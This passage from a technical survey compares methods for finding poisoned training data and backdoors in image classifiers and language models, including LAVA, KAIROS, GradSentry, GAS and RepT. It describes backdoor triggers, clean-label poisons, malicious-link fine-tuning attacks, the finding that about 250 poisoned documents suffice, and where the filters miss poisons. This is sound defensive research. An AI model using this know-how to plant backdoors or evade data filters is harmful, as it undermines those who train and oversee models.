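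The second test was a feature-collision attack that blended one photograph of a cat into 50 pictures of frogs (0.1% of the data) and kept the label "frog", so that the model would learn to classify that cat as a frog. LAVA found 40 of the 50 poisons (80%) after removing 11,000 images. At that precision, about 0.4%, a reviewer would have to look at 275 images for each poison found.

An appendix also tests a dirty-label backdoor on a German traffic-sign dataset, using a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image as the trigger. The 5,000 images valued lowest by the best method included all 1,764 poisoned images, while KNN-Shapley, the second-best method, needed about 11,000 to include them all.

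| Attack | Poisons | Images removed | Poisons caught | Clean images lost | Poisons left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Square | 2,500 | 10,000 | 2,000 or more | 8,000 or fewer | 500 or fewer | 20% or more |
| Hello Kitty blend | 1,764 | 5,000 | 1,764 | 3,236 | 0 | 35% |
| Feature collision | 50 | 11,000 | 40 | 10,960 | 10 | 0.4% |

These figures can only be recall, like those for label errors, even though the paper defines detection rate as precision. For precision to be 80%, 8,800 of the 11,000 removed images would have to be poisoned.

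LAVA's recall on the clean-label feature-collision attack was almost as good as on Trojan Square. It needed to remove 22% of the data to find 80% of the poisons, compared with 20% for Trojan Square. Its precision was much lower because there were only one-fiftieth as many poisons to find. LAVA needed about 60% fewer removals than the best of the other methods, which implies that method needed roughly 27,500, or 55% of the data, compared with 80% for a random ranking.

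CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so at least 6,000 of the 11,000 images removed in the frog test were not labelled "frog". A defender who knew the target class could catch every poison by inspecting only the 5,000 images with that label.

Class sizes may also have helped LAVA against Trojan Square. If the poisoned images all came from other classes, about 7,500 training images, or 15% of the data, were labelled "airplane", compared with 10% of the validation images. Optimal transport has to match the surplus with validation images of other classes, which raises the transport cost of airplane-labelled images. In a separate experiment on a clean dataset with twice as many frog images as images of any other class, removing low-value images rebalanced the classes. Class imbalance would not help LAVA detect an attack that kept the classes balanced.

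The researchers also retrained the model after each stage of removal. For Trojan Square, attack success began to fall early when they removed images using LAVA's ranking, but only after they had removed more than 13,000 images using the other rankings. This is surprising for TracIn computed on the validation set, which had found poisons far better than the remaining methods. Removing images by a ranking can apparently eliminate many of the poisons and still leave enough to keep the backdoor working.

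For the feature-collision attack, removing training points by LAVA value cut the model's confidence that the cat was a frog to below 40%. With ten classes, "frog" could still be the model's first choice at just under 40%, so the result does not establish that the attack failed.

### SAVA and the methods that fell behind

LAVA compares every training point with every validation point, and the memory this takes grows with the product of the two numbers. Kessler, Le and Nguyen (2024), in *SAVA*, put the cost of a full table for 100,000 training and 100,000 validation points at 74 gigabytes. Their method splits both datasets into batches, solves a small transport problem for each pair of batches, and then solves one more problem that treats each batch as a single point. The last solution supplies a weight $\bar\pi_{ij}$ for training batch $i$ and validation batch $j$. The score of a training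 point $z$ in batch $i$ is

$$s(z) = \sum_j \bar\pi_{ij}\, g_{ij}(z)$$

where $g_{ij}(z)$ is LAVA's calibrated gradient for $z$ within that pair of batches. As in LAVA, a high gradient means a low data value.

Kessler and colleagues also corrected the theorem that was supposed to recover exact differences between LAVA values from the smoothed transport problem. The original proof omitted the requirement that transported amounts cannot be negative, and it used the wrong formula for the smoothing term. The corrected expression contains a quantity from the unsmoothed problem, so the smoothed solution alone does not always give the exact difference.

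Their CIFAR-10 tests compare several scores on four kinds of bad data. They randomised 30% of the labels, added noise to 30% of the images, planted the Trojan Square backdoor in 10%, or planted feature-collision poisons in 10%. For each score, they measured how much of the bad data fell in the lowest-valued quarter of the training set.

| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy images | Trojan Square | Feature collision |
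|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVA | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| KNN-Shapley | Good | Behind SAVA | Good | Poor |
| Data-OOB | Good | Behind SAVA | Poor | Poor |
| Influence functions | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| TracIn | No better than random | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The entries summarise curves and descriptions because Kessler and colleagues give few exact rates. Even a perfect ranking could not reach 100% in the first two columns, because there are 15,000 bad images and a quarter of 50,000 is only 12,500. LAVA itself ran out of memory on the full dataset.

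The good result on feature collision is less impressive than it looks because the test poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. That is 5,000 images, as many as a whole class and a hundred times as many as in LAVA's test. An attacker who wants to change the model's output on one photograph does not need that many, and adding so many changes the training distribution enough for a method that compares distributions to detect them.

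SAVA was also tested on Clothing1M, a collection of more than a million web images with naturally occurring label errors. A classifier trained on all of it reached 67.6% accuracy, and pruning by SAVA values raised this to 70.0%. The gain is evidence that pruning helps with natural label noise, but it does not show how many of the removed images were mislabelled.

### Why a wrong label gives a backdoor away

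KNN-Shapley did well on Trojan Square and badly on feature collision because it compares each image's label with those of its neighbours. A ship image with a small square added still lies among validation ships, so the label "airplane" lowers its score, as wrong labels did for the pattern-based watermarks. Feature collision uses clean-label poisons, which have the same label as most of the images around them unless the embedding picks up the features the attacker mixed in.

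Transport methods measure distance in features as well as labels, so the ship labelled "airplane" is far from every validation image. A frog with some cat blended into it can be matched to a validation frog with no added label distance, so only the change in its features separates the two. This makes LAVA and SAVA less dependent on labels than KNN-Shapley, but they lose this advantage if the attacker keeps the poisons' features close to those of clean frogs.

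For influence scores, the effect of the label follows from a short calculation. In the last layer of a classifier, the gradient for one input is $(p - y)\,h^{\top}$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities, $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ contains the features that enter the layer. The product of two gradients, which TracIn adds up over training, is then

$$\bigl[(p-y)\cdot(p'-y')\bigr]\,\bigl[h\cdot h'\bigr]$$

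Suppose a training image of a dog with a trigger is labelled "cat", and its features are similar to those of a clean validation dog, with $h\cdot h'=1$. Early in training, the model gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for each image. With "cat" listed first, the errors are $(-0.5, 0.5)$ for the poisoned image and $(0.5, -0.5)$ for the validation image, so the product is −0.5 and the poisoned image looks harmful. If its label were "dog", as in a clean-label attack, the product would be +0.5 and the image would look as helpful as any other dog.

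The signal from the wrong label can also fade once the model has learned the trigger and no longer makes an error on the poisoned images. It might then give the poisoned image a probability of 0.99 for "cat" and the clean dog 0.99 for "dog". The product is now −0.0002, 2,500 times weaker than before. An influence score from a fully trained pilot model can therefore miss even a dirty-label backdoor. This may explain why TracIn did well on Trojan Square in LAVA's tests and poorly in SAVA's, since TracIn's result depends on how much the early stages of training contribute to its sum.

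Leave-one-out and Shapley values computed for the real model reveal a poisoned point only if it lowers performance on clean data. A mislabelled ship image does this at least slightly. A frog image doctored to make the model misclassify a target cat image harms predictions only on validation cats that resemble the target. Few validation images, if any, fit that description, so averaging over the whole validation set would dilute the harm.

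Data-OOB uses no validation set, but poisoned images in a batch can raise one another's values, much as duplicates do. The trees trained without a given poisoned image still trained on most of the others. If they have learned to associate the square with "airplane", they will predict the image's false label and give it a high value. A clean-label poison is even more likely to get a high value, because the trees would predict its label even without a trigger.

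Sun, Shen and Kwon (2024), in *2D-OOB*, provide direct evidence that trees learn the trigger in this way. Their method gives a score to every cell of a data point, which for an image means every pixel value. Each of 1,000 trees sees a random selection of images and a random quarter of the cells. For cell $j$ of image $i$, the score is

$$\psi_{ij} = \frac{\text{trees that left out } i \text{, used } j \text{ and predict } y_i}{\text{trees that left out } i \text{ and used } j}$$

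Each score averages the predictions of roughly 90 trees. The experiment used five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 1,000 training images per pair and Trojan or BadNets squares planted in 15% of one class. The squares covered about 1% of the cells. In a bird relabelled "cat", the cells in the square scored highest and those showing the bird scored lower, because only the square linked the image to that label.

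Ranking the cells from highest to lowest located the triggers with an average area under the detection curve of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for a nearest-neighbour version. Sun and colleagues ranked cells only in images they already knew to be poisoned, so the result does not provide a way to find such images. Once a defender has confirmed that one image is poisoned, they could use the map to cut out the trigger and paste it onto clean images. This would give the filter an example of the attack, which it otherwise lacks.

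### KAIROS and the size of the poisoned group

Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025), in *KAIROS*, replace optimal transport with a simpler comparison of distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy. The feature part of a training point's score is its average similarity to the validation points minus its average similarity to the other training points:

$$v(x_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} k(x_i, x_j^{\text{val}}) \;-\; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} k(x_i, x_j)$$

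Here $k$ is a similarity that falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart, and $M$ and $N$ are the sizes of the validation and training sets. This feature part of the score is low for a point in a region where the training data is denser than the validation data. For the label part, a classifier trained on the validation set predicts class probabilities for the training point, and the score falls as the distance between those probabilities and the point's own label grows. The final score weights the label part by 0.03 and the feature part by 0.97, which mainly puts the two on a similar scale.

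Like LAVA, KAIROS derives its formula from the effect of giving one point slightly more weight, but without LAVA's approximations. In a test against the leave-one-out ranking, LAVA found 60 of the top 100 points and KAIROS found 99.

A batch of poisons weakens several of the older scores, but it makes the poisons easier to find with the feature part of KAIROS. Suppose a poisoned image has a similarity of 0.5 to every clean image in the training and validation sets, and 0.7 to the other poisons, which share its trigger. If 3% of the training set is poisoned, its score is $0.5 - (0.97 \times 0.5 + 0.03 \times 0.7)$, or −0.006, while a clean image with a similarity of 0.5 to everything scores zero. The gap is 0.2 times the poisoned share, so at 0.1% it would be 0.0002, which ordinary variation between images could easily hide.

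The attack tests used 10,000 training points and only 300 clean validation points. On CIFAR-10, Zhu, Prashant and colleagues planted BadNets or feature-collision poisons in 3% of the images. In separate tests on AG News articles, they poisoned 10% of the data with either a clean-label backdoor triggered by writing style or malicious fine-tuning examples for a language model. They plot the results as curves without stating rates.

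KAIROS found the BadNets and style poisons much faster than LAVA. The two were about equal on the fine-tuning data, and LAVA was slightly ahead at the start of the feature-collision ranking. Data-OOB did poorly on the feature-collision and style attacks, and could not be run on the fine-tuning data because it would have to train a language model many times. KNN-Shapley and DVRL, the reinforcement-learning method from the label-error benchmark, trailed KAIROS on all four attacks.

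The fine-tuning result is hard to interpret. The paper calls the attack LISA but cites a work whose title describes a defence against harmful fine-tuning. The poisons may therefore have been openly harmful examples. Such text is much easier to find than a hidden trigger because its content differs from that of news articles.

LAVA's weak result on BadNets also contrasts with its success on Trojan Square, a similar attack. The size of the validation set is a likely reason. In a test with noisy film reviews, LAVA needed about 9,000 validation points to reach a detection accuracy of 77%, and KAIROS needed 30. With a method that needs so few, a defender can check a few hundred points by hand instead of relying on a filter such as Meta-Sift to pick a clean set out of suspect data.

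### GradSentry: scoring the shape of a gradient

Image classifiers have a short list of labels, so a filter can check whether an example's label matches those of its neighbours. A language model's training examples are questions or instructions with free-form answers, and two correct answers may have no words in common. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing examples by looking at each one's gradient on its own.

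The method uses the language model before fine-tuning. For each training example, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into a probability for each word in its vocabulary. This gradient is a large matrix $G_i$, so to save time the method keeps only the first eighth of its rows and of its columns.

The next step breaks the matrix down by singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. If one value is much larger than the rest, training on the example would push the layer in essentially one direction. If many are of similar size, the push is spread over many directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$, divides each by their total to get shares $p_j$, and computes the normalised entropy

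$$\bar H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy is 0 when a single direction has all the strength and 1 when all 16 have equal strength. Two equal directions give 0.25, four give 0.5 and eight give 0.75. Zhao, Xu and colleagues found that poisoned examples have higher entropy than clean ones. They attribute this to poisoned examples having to maintain the normal task and also link the trigger to the malicious output, which spreads the gradient out.

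In the last step, the method fits a smooth curve to the distribution of entropies and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the peak of low values and the peak of high values. If it finds no clear pair of peaks, it uses 0.7. It then removes every example whose entropy is above the threshold.

GradSentry scores the shape of an example's gradient by its entropy, which would stay the same if the gradient doubled. The score needs no validation set and doesn't measure whether the example helps or harms performance. A correct example with an unusually spread-out gradient gets a bad score even if it is useful.

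The main tests fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, with 10% of each poisoned. The four triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, words placed in several parts of the input, and a biblical writing style. Every poisoned answer ended with an invitation to click a malicious link. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 50% to 99.5% of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the retrained models never produced the link. Compared with the undefended model, accuracy on normal questions fell by at most 1.7 percentage points and sometimes rose.

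On three of the datasets the F1 score was above 97%, but on WebQA it was between 70% and 73%. When recall is 100%, precision follows from F1 alone:

$$F_1 = \frac{2P}{P+1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

For the rare-word attack, an F1 of 71.5% with full recall implies a precision of 0.715/1.285, or about 56%. The filter therefore removed about 610 WebQA examples, of which 340 were poisoned and about 270 were clean.

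Zhao, Xu and colleagues compared GradSentry with two clustering filters. CUBE trains a small encoder and clusters the examples by their internal representations. GraCeFul compresses per-example gradients and then clusters them. The precision figures here are calculated from the reported recall and F1 scores.

| Filter | Recall | Precision | Attack success after filtering | Average share kept when all data is clean |
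|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | 100% | 54% to 99.8% | 0% in all 16 settings | 97% |
| GraCeFul | 89% to 100% | 100% | 0% in 15 settings, 0.3% in one | 79% |
| CUBE | 98% to 100% | 19% to 55% | 0% in all 16 settings | 73% |

GraCeFul removed no clean examples from any of the 16 poisoned datasets, so it removed less clean data than GradSentry at a 10% poison rate. It did much worse on unpoisoned data, keeping only 52% of WebQA. Clustering methods such as GraCeFul and the k-means split used for label errors can divide a dataset even when there is nothing to separate. GradSentry kept 89% of the unpoisoned WebQA data and more than 99% of each of the other datasets. Since a defender does not know beforehand whether an attack has taken place, this difference may matter more than precision on poisoned data.

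Clustering also depends on the relative size of the groups. When Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%, GradSentry's recall stayed at 100%. Its average F1 was about 82% at shares of 5% or less. At shares above 50%, its average F1 was 99%, while the F1 of both clustering methods fell to 50% or lower.

There is a simpler possible explanation for GradSentry's success than the one in the paper. For a language model, the last-layer gradient is a sum with one term for each word or word fragment that the model has to predict:

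$$G = \sum_t (p_t - y_t)\,h_t^{\top}$$

Each term has rank one, so the matrix cannot have more non-zero singular values than there are terms. Training usually counts only the answer towards the loss, so a three-token answer gives at most three non-zero singular values and an entropy of at most 0.40. Adding an invitation to click a link makes the answer much longer and allows the entropy to rise. The filter may therefore be responding partly to the length and variety of the answer rather than to the backdoor itself.

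All 16 settings use the same malicious ending, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the method, adds ordinary sentences to the question and keeps half or more of the correct answer before the link. Recall stayed at 100%, but this attack still used the malicious ending. A stronger test would replace one short answer with another of the same length, such as a wrong name. Until someone runs that test, the perfect recall is best read as a result about attacks that append text to an answer.

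The choice of layer also matters a great deal. With gradients from several middle layers, the automatic threshold gave an F1 of about 18%, which is what a filter would score by flagging the whole dataset. The best threshold also varied between language models, from about 0.70 to 0.80, so a defender cannot reuse one model's threshold on another.

### How many surviving poisons still matter

A filter with 80% recall may not prevent a backdoor, because the backdoor depends on the 20% of poisons that the filter misses. Researchers used to express the number of poisons a backdoor needs as a percentage of the training data. This implied that an attacker would need more poisons for a larger dataset, and that a filter would only have to reduce the poisoned share below some level.

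Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on datasets of up to 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments). A working backdoor required a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, and 250 were enough at every model size. Davies and Gal (2025), in a summary with the same title, point out that the largest model saw more than 20 times as much training data as the smallest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead.

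If the attacker needs a fixed number of poisons to survive, a filter with recall $r$ multiplies the number the attacker has to plant by $1/(1-r)$. For 250 to survive, the attacker must plant 1,250 if recall is 80% and 25,000 if it is 99%. This assumes that recall stays the same as the batch grows. It might instead rise with KAIROS, because a larger batch stands out more, or fall with Data-OOB, because the model learns the trigger more thoroughly from more poisons.

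If the number of poisons stays constant, they also become rarer as datasets grow. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* reports that the poisons made up only 0.00016% of the data. In the KAIROS example, the gap between poisoned and clean scores is proportional to the poisoned share, so it would be almost 20,000 times smaller than at 3%. GradSentry avoids that problem by scoring each example separately. But even if it flagged only 0.06% of clean documents, its lowest rate on any clean dataset, fewer than three in every thousand flagged documents would be poisoned. The scores would also have no second peak to use in setting the threshold. Zhao and colleagues have not tested GradSentry on training from scratch.

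Anthropic describes the backdoors in the study as simple and triggering low-stakes behaviour, and other attacks may need more or fewer than 250 poisons. LAVA's feature-collision test used only 50, because the attacker wanted to change how a single image was classified. The 500 poisons that LAVA may leave behind in the Trojan Square test are 1.25% of the remaining data, but neither that share nor the comparison with 250 documents is enough to tell whether an image classifier would still learn the square.

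GradSentry's comparison tables show that a filter can miss some poisons and still prevent the attack. In WebQA, GraCeFul caught about 89% of the 340 poisons, missing between 35 and 39 depending on the trigger. The missed poisons made up slightly more than 1% of the filtered data, yet attack success after fine-tuning was 0% each time. They may have been unusual examples from which the model learned the trigger poorly, so 39 poisons chosen by an attacker might be more effective.

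The researchers could establish this because they had the triggers and could test them on the finished model. A defender with only clean validation data cannot measure attack success, and the model's accuracy on that data would look normal whether or not the surviving poisons had worked.

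## Experiments that start from a known bad output

A defender who has caught a model making a suspicious mistake has better evidence than a clean validation set provides. They can rank the training points by their influence on that mistake, remove the highest-ranked points and retrain.

Starting from a known bad output can only help screen data for the next training run, because a pilot model must first learn the bad behaviour and someone must notice it.

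The defender measures influence on the label the model gave, not on the correct one. If a model classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, the defender suspects the training points that lowered the model's loss on "speed limit".

### Why raw influence misses a well-learned poison

Poisons should rank high on such a list, since they caused the output. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, checked this with a test they made unrealistically easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". These networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane. Networks trained without the zeros classified new ones at close to chance, so the 150 zeros clearly caused the "aeroplane" label. Yet none of the four influence methods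 tested, including influence functions and TracIn, consistently put zeros among the five most influential training images, and influence functions put frogs there instead.

This happens because the gradient of the loss shrinks as a model becomes confident. The zeros all look alike and are easy to learn, so their training losses were usually several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the photographs. In the last layer of a two-class network, a zero whose label has a probability of 0.999 has a gradient 1/400 as long as that of a difficult photograph whose label has a probability of 0.6, if their features are equally long. If the zero's gradient points in exactly the same direction as that of the bad output (a cosine of 1) and the photograph's is almost unrelated (a cosine of 0.05), the photograph still has 20 times as much influence.

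Planting poisons in a batch makes this worse. They all train the model to do the same thing, so each one lowers the loss on the others, and when the batch works well, each poison tends to look unimportant. Influence functions are affected most because they use only the finished model. TracIn, which also uses earlier checkpoints, did better in the test, but still poorly.

### GAS: comparing directions only

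Gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS, is Hammoudeh and Lowd's version of TracIn with every gradient divided by its length. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

$$\text{GAS}(z, z') = \sum_t \eta_t \, \frac{\nabla L_t(z)^{\top}\, \nabla L_t(z')}{\|\nabla L_t(z)\| \, \|\nabla L_t(z')\|}$$

where $z'$ is the bad output with the label the model gave it. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In the example above, the zero now scores 1 and the photograph 0.05.

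Dividing by the length of the bad output's own gradient changes how much weight each checkpoint gets in the sum, but not the ranking at any single checkpoint. That gradient tends to be longest early in training and whenever the model's prediction differs from its eventual answer. Without the division, those checkpoints would dominate the sum.

In the test with the zeros, every normalised method consistently filled the top five places with zeros, and GAS had the best overall ranking. Normalising raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) up to 25-fold. AUPRC summarises precision at every level of recall. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of bad points in the data for a random one.

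A second version, GAS-L, normalises each layer separately. In one pair of backdoor tests, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the network's parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so the layers between them had little influence.

Normalising discards some information, because a long gradient does move the model further. To see how much this matters on ordinary data, Hammoudeh and Lowd picked clean test images, removed the training points that each method ranked as most influential on them, and retrained. Removing points by the normalised rankings raised the error rate on those images at least as much as removing them by the original rankings, so the lost information seems to matter little for this purpose.

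### Finding the target and setting the budget

GAS can also help a defender who does not yet know which output is bad. Hammoudeh and Lowd compute the scores of all training points for each output under suspicion. For an ordinary output, the scores roughly follow a bell curve. For an attacker's target, the poisons form a separate clump at the high end. The method converts each score $v_i$ into

$$\sigma_i = \frac{v_i - \text{median}(v)}{Q(v)}$$

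where $Q$ is a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. It then ranks the outputs by their $\kappa$th-largest $\sigma$. With 25,000 training points and $\kappa = 10$, an output whose scores follow a bell curve would have a tenth-largest value of about 3.4. If 50 poisons each scored at least 8 on some output, that output would stand out clearly. Attacks with fewer than $\kappa$ poisons are much harder to detect.

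Once it has a target, the method removes every training point whose $\sigma$ is above a cut-off, retrains the model and checks the target again. If the model still gives the bad answer, the method recalculates the scores and removes more points. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess in advance how many points to remove. Because the method repeats these steps until the bad answer is gone, the attack success rate on that target always ends at zero, so the informative result is how much data the method removed. The counts below are calculated from the average percentages for GAS.

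| Attack | Training set | Attack success before | Poisons removed | Clean points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image backdoor | 10,000 images, 150 poisoned | 90.5% | 131 (87.6%) | 49 (0.50%) |
| Clean-label image poison | 25,000 images, 50 poisoned | 77.9% | 33 (65.1%) | 5 (0.02%) |
| Text poison | 67,349 film-review examples plus 50 poisons | 97.9% | 50 (99.6%) | 13 (0.02%) |

Accuracy on normal data changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The clean-label result shows how much a known target helps. Removing about 38 images was enough to correct the model's output on the target, even though about 17 poisons stayed in the data. LAVA, working from clean validation data, had to remove 11,000 images to find 40 of 50 feature-collision poisons. The two attacks differ, but both use plausible labels and place poisons near the target in feature space.

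Correcting one triggered image does not guarantee that the backdoor will fail on others. After the method had corrected a single target, the image backdoor still worked on 11.9% of triggered images with GAS and 6.7% with GAS-L. In a speech recogniser, the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a short burst of noise fell from 100% to 4.7% with GAS.

The search for unknown targets was almost perfect on the backdoors and the text attack, and it usually ranked the target of the clean-label attack first. All these tests used successful attacks in which poisons were rare. If a tenth of the data is poisoned, the poisons may be too common to look like outliers.

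### Poisons that stand in for one another

In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added a red square as a trigger to 20 of about 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, then ranked all the images by their influence on triggered test images. Influence functions placed only 2 of the 20 poisoned images in the top 190, a problem that better gradients would not solve.

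To test whether the approximation was at fault, they then trained 39 networks, each without one of the ten highest-ranked images, the ten lowest-ranked images or the remaining poisons. The true leave-one-out effect of many poisons was almost as small as that of clean images. Random variation between training runs may have blurred these results, but redundancy would also make the effects small, because the other 19 poisons still teach the trigger when one is removed. In a similar test with 50 poisons, removing a random half of the training data did not change the model's score for the wrong answer.

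A poison makes a visible difference only when few others are present. Lin and colleagues therefore measure its average effect on random subsets of different sizes:

$$\text{AME}(z) = \mathbb{E}_p\, \mathbb{E}_S \bigl[\, U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S) \,\bigr]$$

The average marginal effect (AME) of a training point is the average change in $U(S)$ when that point is added to a random subset $S$ of the other training points. $U(S)$ is the score that a model trained on $S$ gives to the bad answer. Each other point is included in $S$ with probability $p$, which is itself drawn at random. If $p$ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the AME equals the Shapley value. For networks trained from scratch, Lin and colleagues use only 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At $p = 0.2$, a subset contains about four of the 20 poisons, so adding one more can still change the score noticeably.

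Like Khaddaj and colleagues, they train models on many random subsets and fit a linear formula, which here predicts $U(S)$. The formula's input for each point is proportional to $1/p$ when the point is in the subset and $-1/(1-p)$ when it is not. With this coding, each point's coefficient equals its AME up to a constant factor.

Ordinary regression would need at least as many models as there are training points. LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to zero, needs fewer because only a few points matter for any one output. If $k$ of the $N$ points matter, the number of models needed grows in proportion to $k \log N$. Lin and colleagues used about 2,500 models for 20 poisons among 50,000 images.

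To limit false alarms, the method also gives every training point a "knockoff", a made-up column of data that has the same statistical pattern but played no part in training. Any positive coefficient on a knockoff must be noise. The method selects a real point only if its coefficient exceeds its knockoff's by a wide enough margin.

With 20 poisons, 95.3% of the points the method selected were poisoned (precision), and it found 58.8% of the poisons (recall), or about 12. With 50 poisons, precision was 96.9% and recall 54.4%. On a feature-collision attack with ten poisons, in which only the last layer of the network was retrained, precision was 96.1% and recall 100%.

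The range of subset sizes was essential. When Lin and colleagues fixed $p$ at 0.5, recall with 50 poisons fell to 3.2%, though they also used half as many models. Fixing $p$ at 0.5 gives every subset equal weight, as the Banzhaf value does. A subset drawn this way contains about 25 of the 50 poisons, which is already enough to make the backdoor work. Khaddaj and colleagues had the same problem with random halves of their data.

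Training 2,500 networks at 108.5 seconds each takes about 75 hours on one machine. But the defender can reuse them for any later bad output, because the subsets do not depend on the output under investigation. Briefly fine-tuning the finished model on each subset took 7.9 seconds, but the results were noisier. With 20 poisons, fine-tuning needed six times as many models to reach a recall of 64.8%.

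### Tracing a contributor

Sometimes the defender needs to know who supplied the poisoned data. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for organisations that train a joint model on data they keep secret from one another. After a bad output, it ranks the contributors without revealing anyone's individual examples.

Camel, an existing method, makes the model approximately "unlearn" each contributor's data in turn and checks whether the error disappears. This works if one contributor supplied all the poisons. If two or more did, the attack still works after any one contributor's data is unlearned, just as leave-one-out can miss a training point that has copies. GAS avoids this problem because, for a given checkpoint, the similarity between two gradients doesn't depend on how many copies of a training point exist.

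Rose and colleagues therefore start from GAS scores, but averaging them over a contributor's data hides a small number of poisons. Suppose five of a contributor's 5,000 images (0.1%) are poisons with a score of 0.8, and the other scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The poisons raise the contributor's average by 0.0008, while the averages of honest contributors typically differ from zero by about 0.0014.

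UTrace instead averages only the $k$ highest GAS scores from each contributor (top-$k$ aggregation). With $k=32$, the malicious contributor in the example scores about 0.37 and an honest one about 0.28, a difference far larger than expected by chance if the clean scores were normally distributed. If $k$ is too small, the selected points may not include the poisons, and if it is too large, clean points outweigh them. On CIFAR-10, performance fell when $k$ was below 16, and 32 worked well for several attacks.

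The main CIFAR-10 tests had ten contributors, of whom one to four were malicious. For a BadNets backdoor, UTrace always ranked the malicious contributors first. It also did well when Rose and colleagues added label noise to the backdoor to mislead the unlearning method. With two malicious contributors, UTrace had a mean average precision of 0.998, compared with 0.484 for unlearning.

Clean-label attacks were harder. For Witches' Brew, an attack on one chosen image, UTrace always ranked a malicious contributor first. But a high rank is not enough to accuse someone. At a threshold that would falsely accuse 0.1% of honest contributors, UTrace caught half of the malicious contributors when each test had one, and none when the poisons came from four. On Sleeper Agent, another clean-label attack, the unlearning method ranked contributors better than UTrace did.

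### Gradients and representations in language models

All these methods compare training points with the bad output, whereas GradSentry looks at each example's gradient on its own. For language models, gradients may not be the right thing to compare. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested gradient-based influence functions against representation similarity, which uses no gradients and compares the internal features the model computes for two texts.

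In one experiment, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B were fine-tuned on harmful instructions that ended in trigger phrases such as "sudo mode". For each triggered output, the experiment measured how many of the top-ranked training examples had the same trigger. The gradient-based rows below cover two approximations to influence functions and a simple product of gradients.

| Model and method | One trigger | Three triggers | Five triggers |
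|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, gradient-based | 73–76% | 21–35% | 25–27% |
| Llama-2, representation similarity | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91.3% |
| Mistral, gradient-based | 73–79% | 28% | 18–19% |
| Mistral, representation similarity | 98.3% | 94.6% | 88.9% |

Gradient-based methods did fairly well with one trigger and badly with several. Representation similarity stayed accurate, but the way accuracy is measured favours it. Retrieving a poison with a different trigger counts as a mistake, even though a defender would want to find that poison, which also teaches the model to give harmful answers and may have contributed to the output. Two prompts that end in the same phrase are also likely to have similar representations, whatever effect they had on training.

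In a second test, the researchers mixed 20 harmful examples without triggers into a set of harmless ones, so that about 8% of the data was harmful. For Llama-2, the top-ranked example was harmful 97.7% of the time with representation similarity and at most 7.3% of the time with gradients. Finding all the harmful examples was harder. Representation similarity covered 51% of them on Llama-2 and 16% on Mistral, compared with about 8% for a random ranking.

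Li and colleagues give several reasons why influence functions fail. For large models, the usual approximations to the Hessian have so little effect that the formula reduces to a product of gradients. It is also unclear when fine-tuning has converged. Finally, the size of a change in the parameters is a poor measure of the change in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama-2's parameters equally far, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. The gradient products in these tests were not normalised, so gradient length could have distorted them, as it did in the test with the zeros. The comparison did not include GAS.

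The same group's next method combines the two approaches. In October 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, introduced Representation Gradient Tracing, or RepT. It gives every example a signature

$$h(z) = \bigl[\, H(z)_{\text{last}},\; g_H(z)_{\text{first}} \,\bigr]$$

The first part of the signature is the model's internal representation at the last token of the prompt. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response. This gradient describes how the representation, rather than the parameters as in an ordinary gradient, would have to change to produce that response. The influence of a training example is the cosine similarity between its signature and that of the bad output.

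For the backdoor test, the researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 instructions by adding the token "TY" at the start and changing the sentiment of the response. On each of three language models, RepT's AUPRC rounded to 1.000, and over 99% of its top 250 examples were poisoned. Six existing gradient-based methods and a layer-normalised version of TracIn scored between 0.038 and 0.113, while a random ranking would score about 0.05.

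Normalising gradients did not close this gap. It helped on a separate test with openly harmful training examples, where layer normalisation raised TracIn's AUPRC on Llama-2 from 0.117 to 0.332, and LESS, which compares gradient directions, reached 0.591. On the backdoor test with the same model, plain TracIn, normalised TracIn and LESS all scored 0.09 or lower. Li and colleagues suggest that the poisoned and clean examples in the backdoor test were too similar for ordinary gradients to separate.

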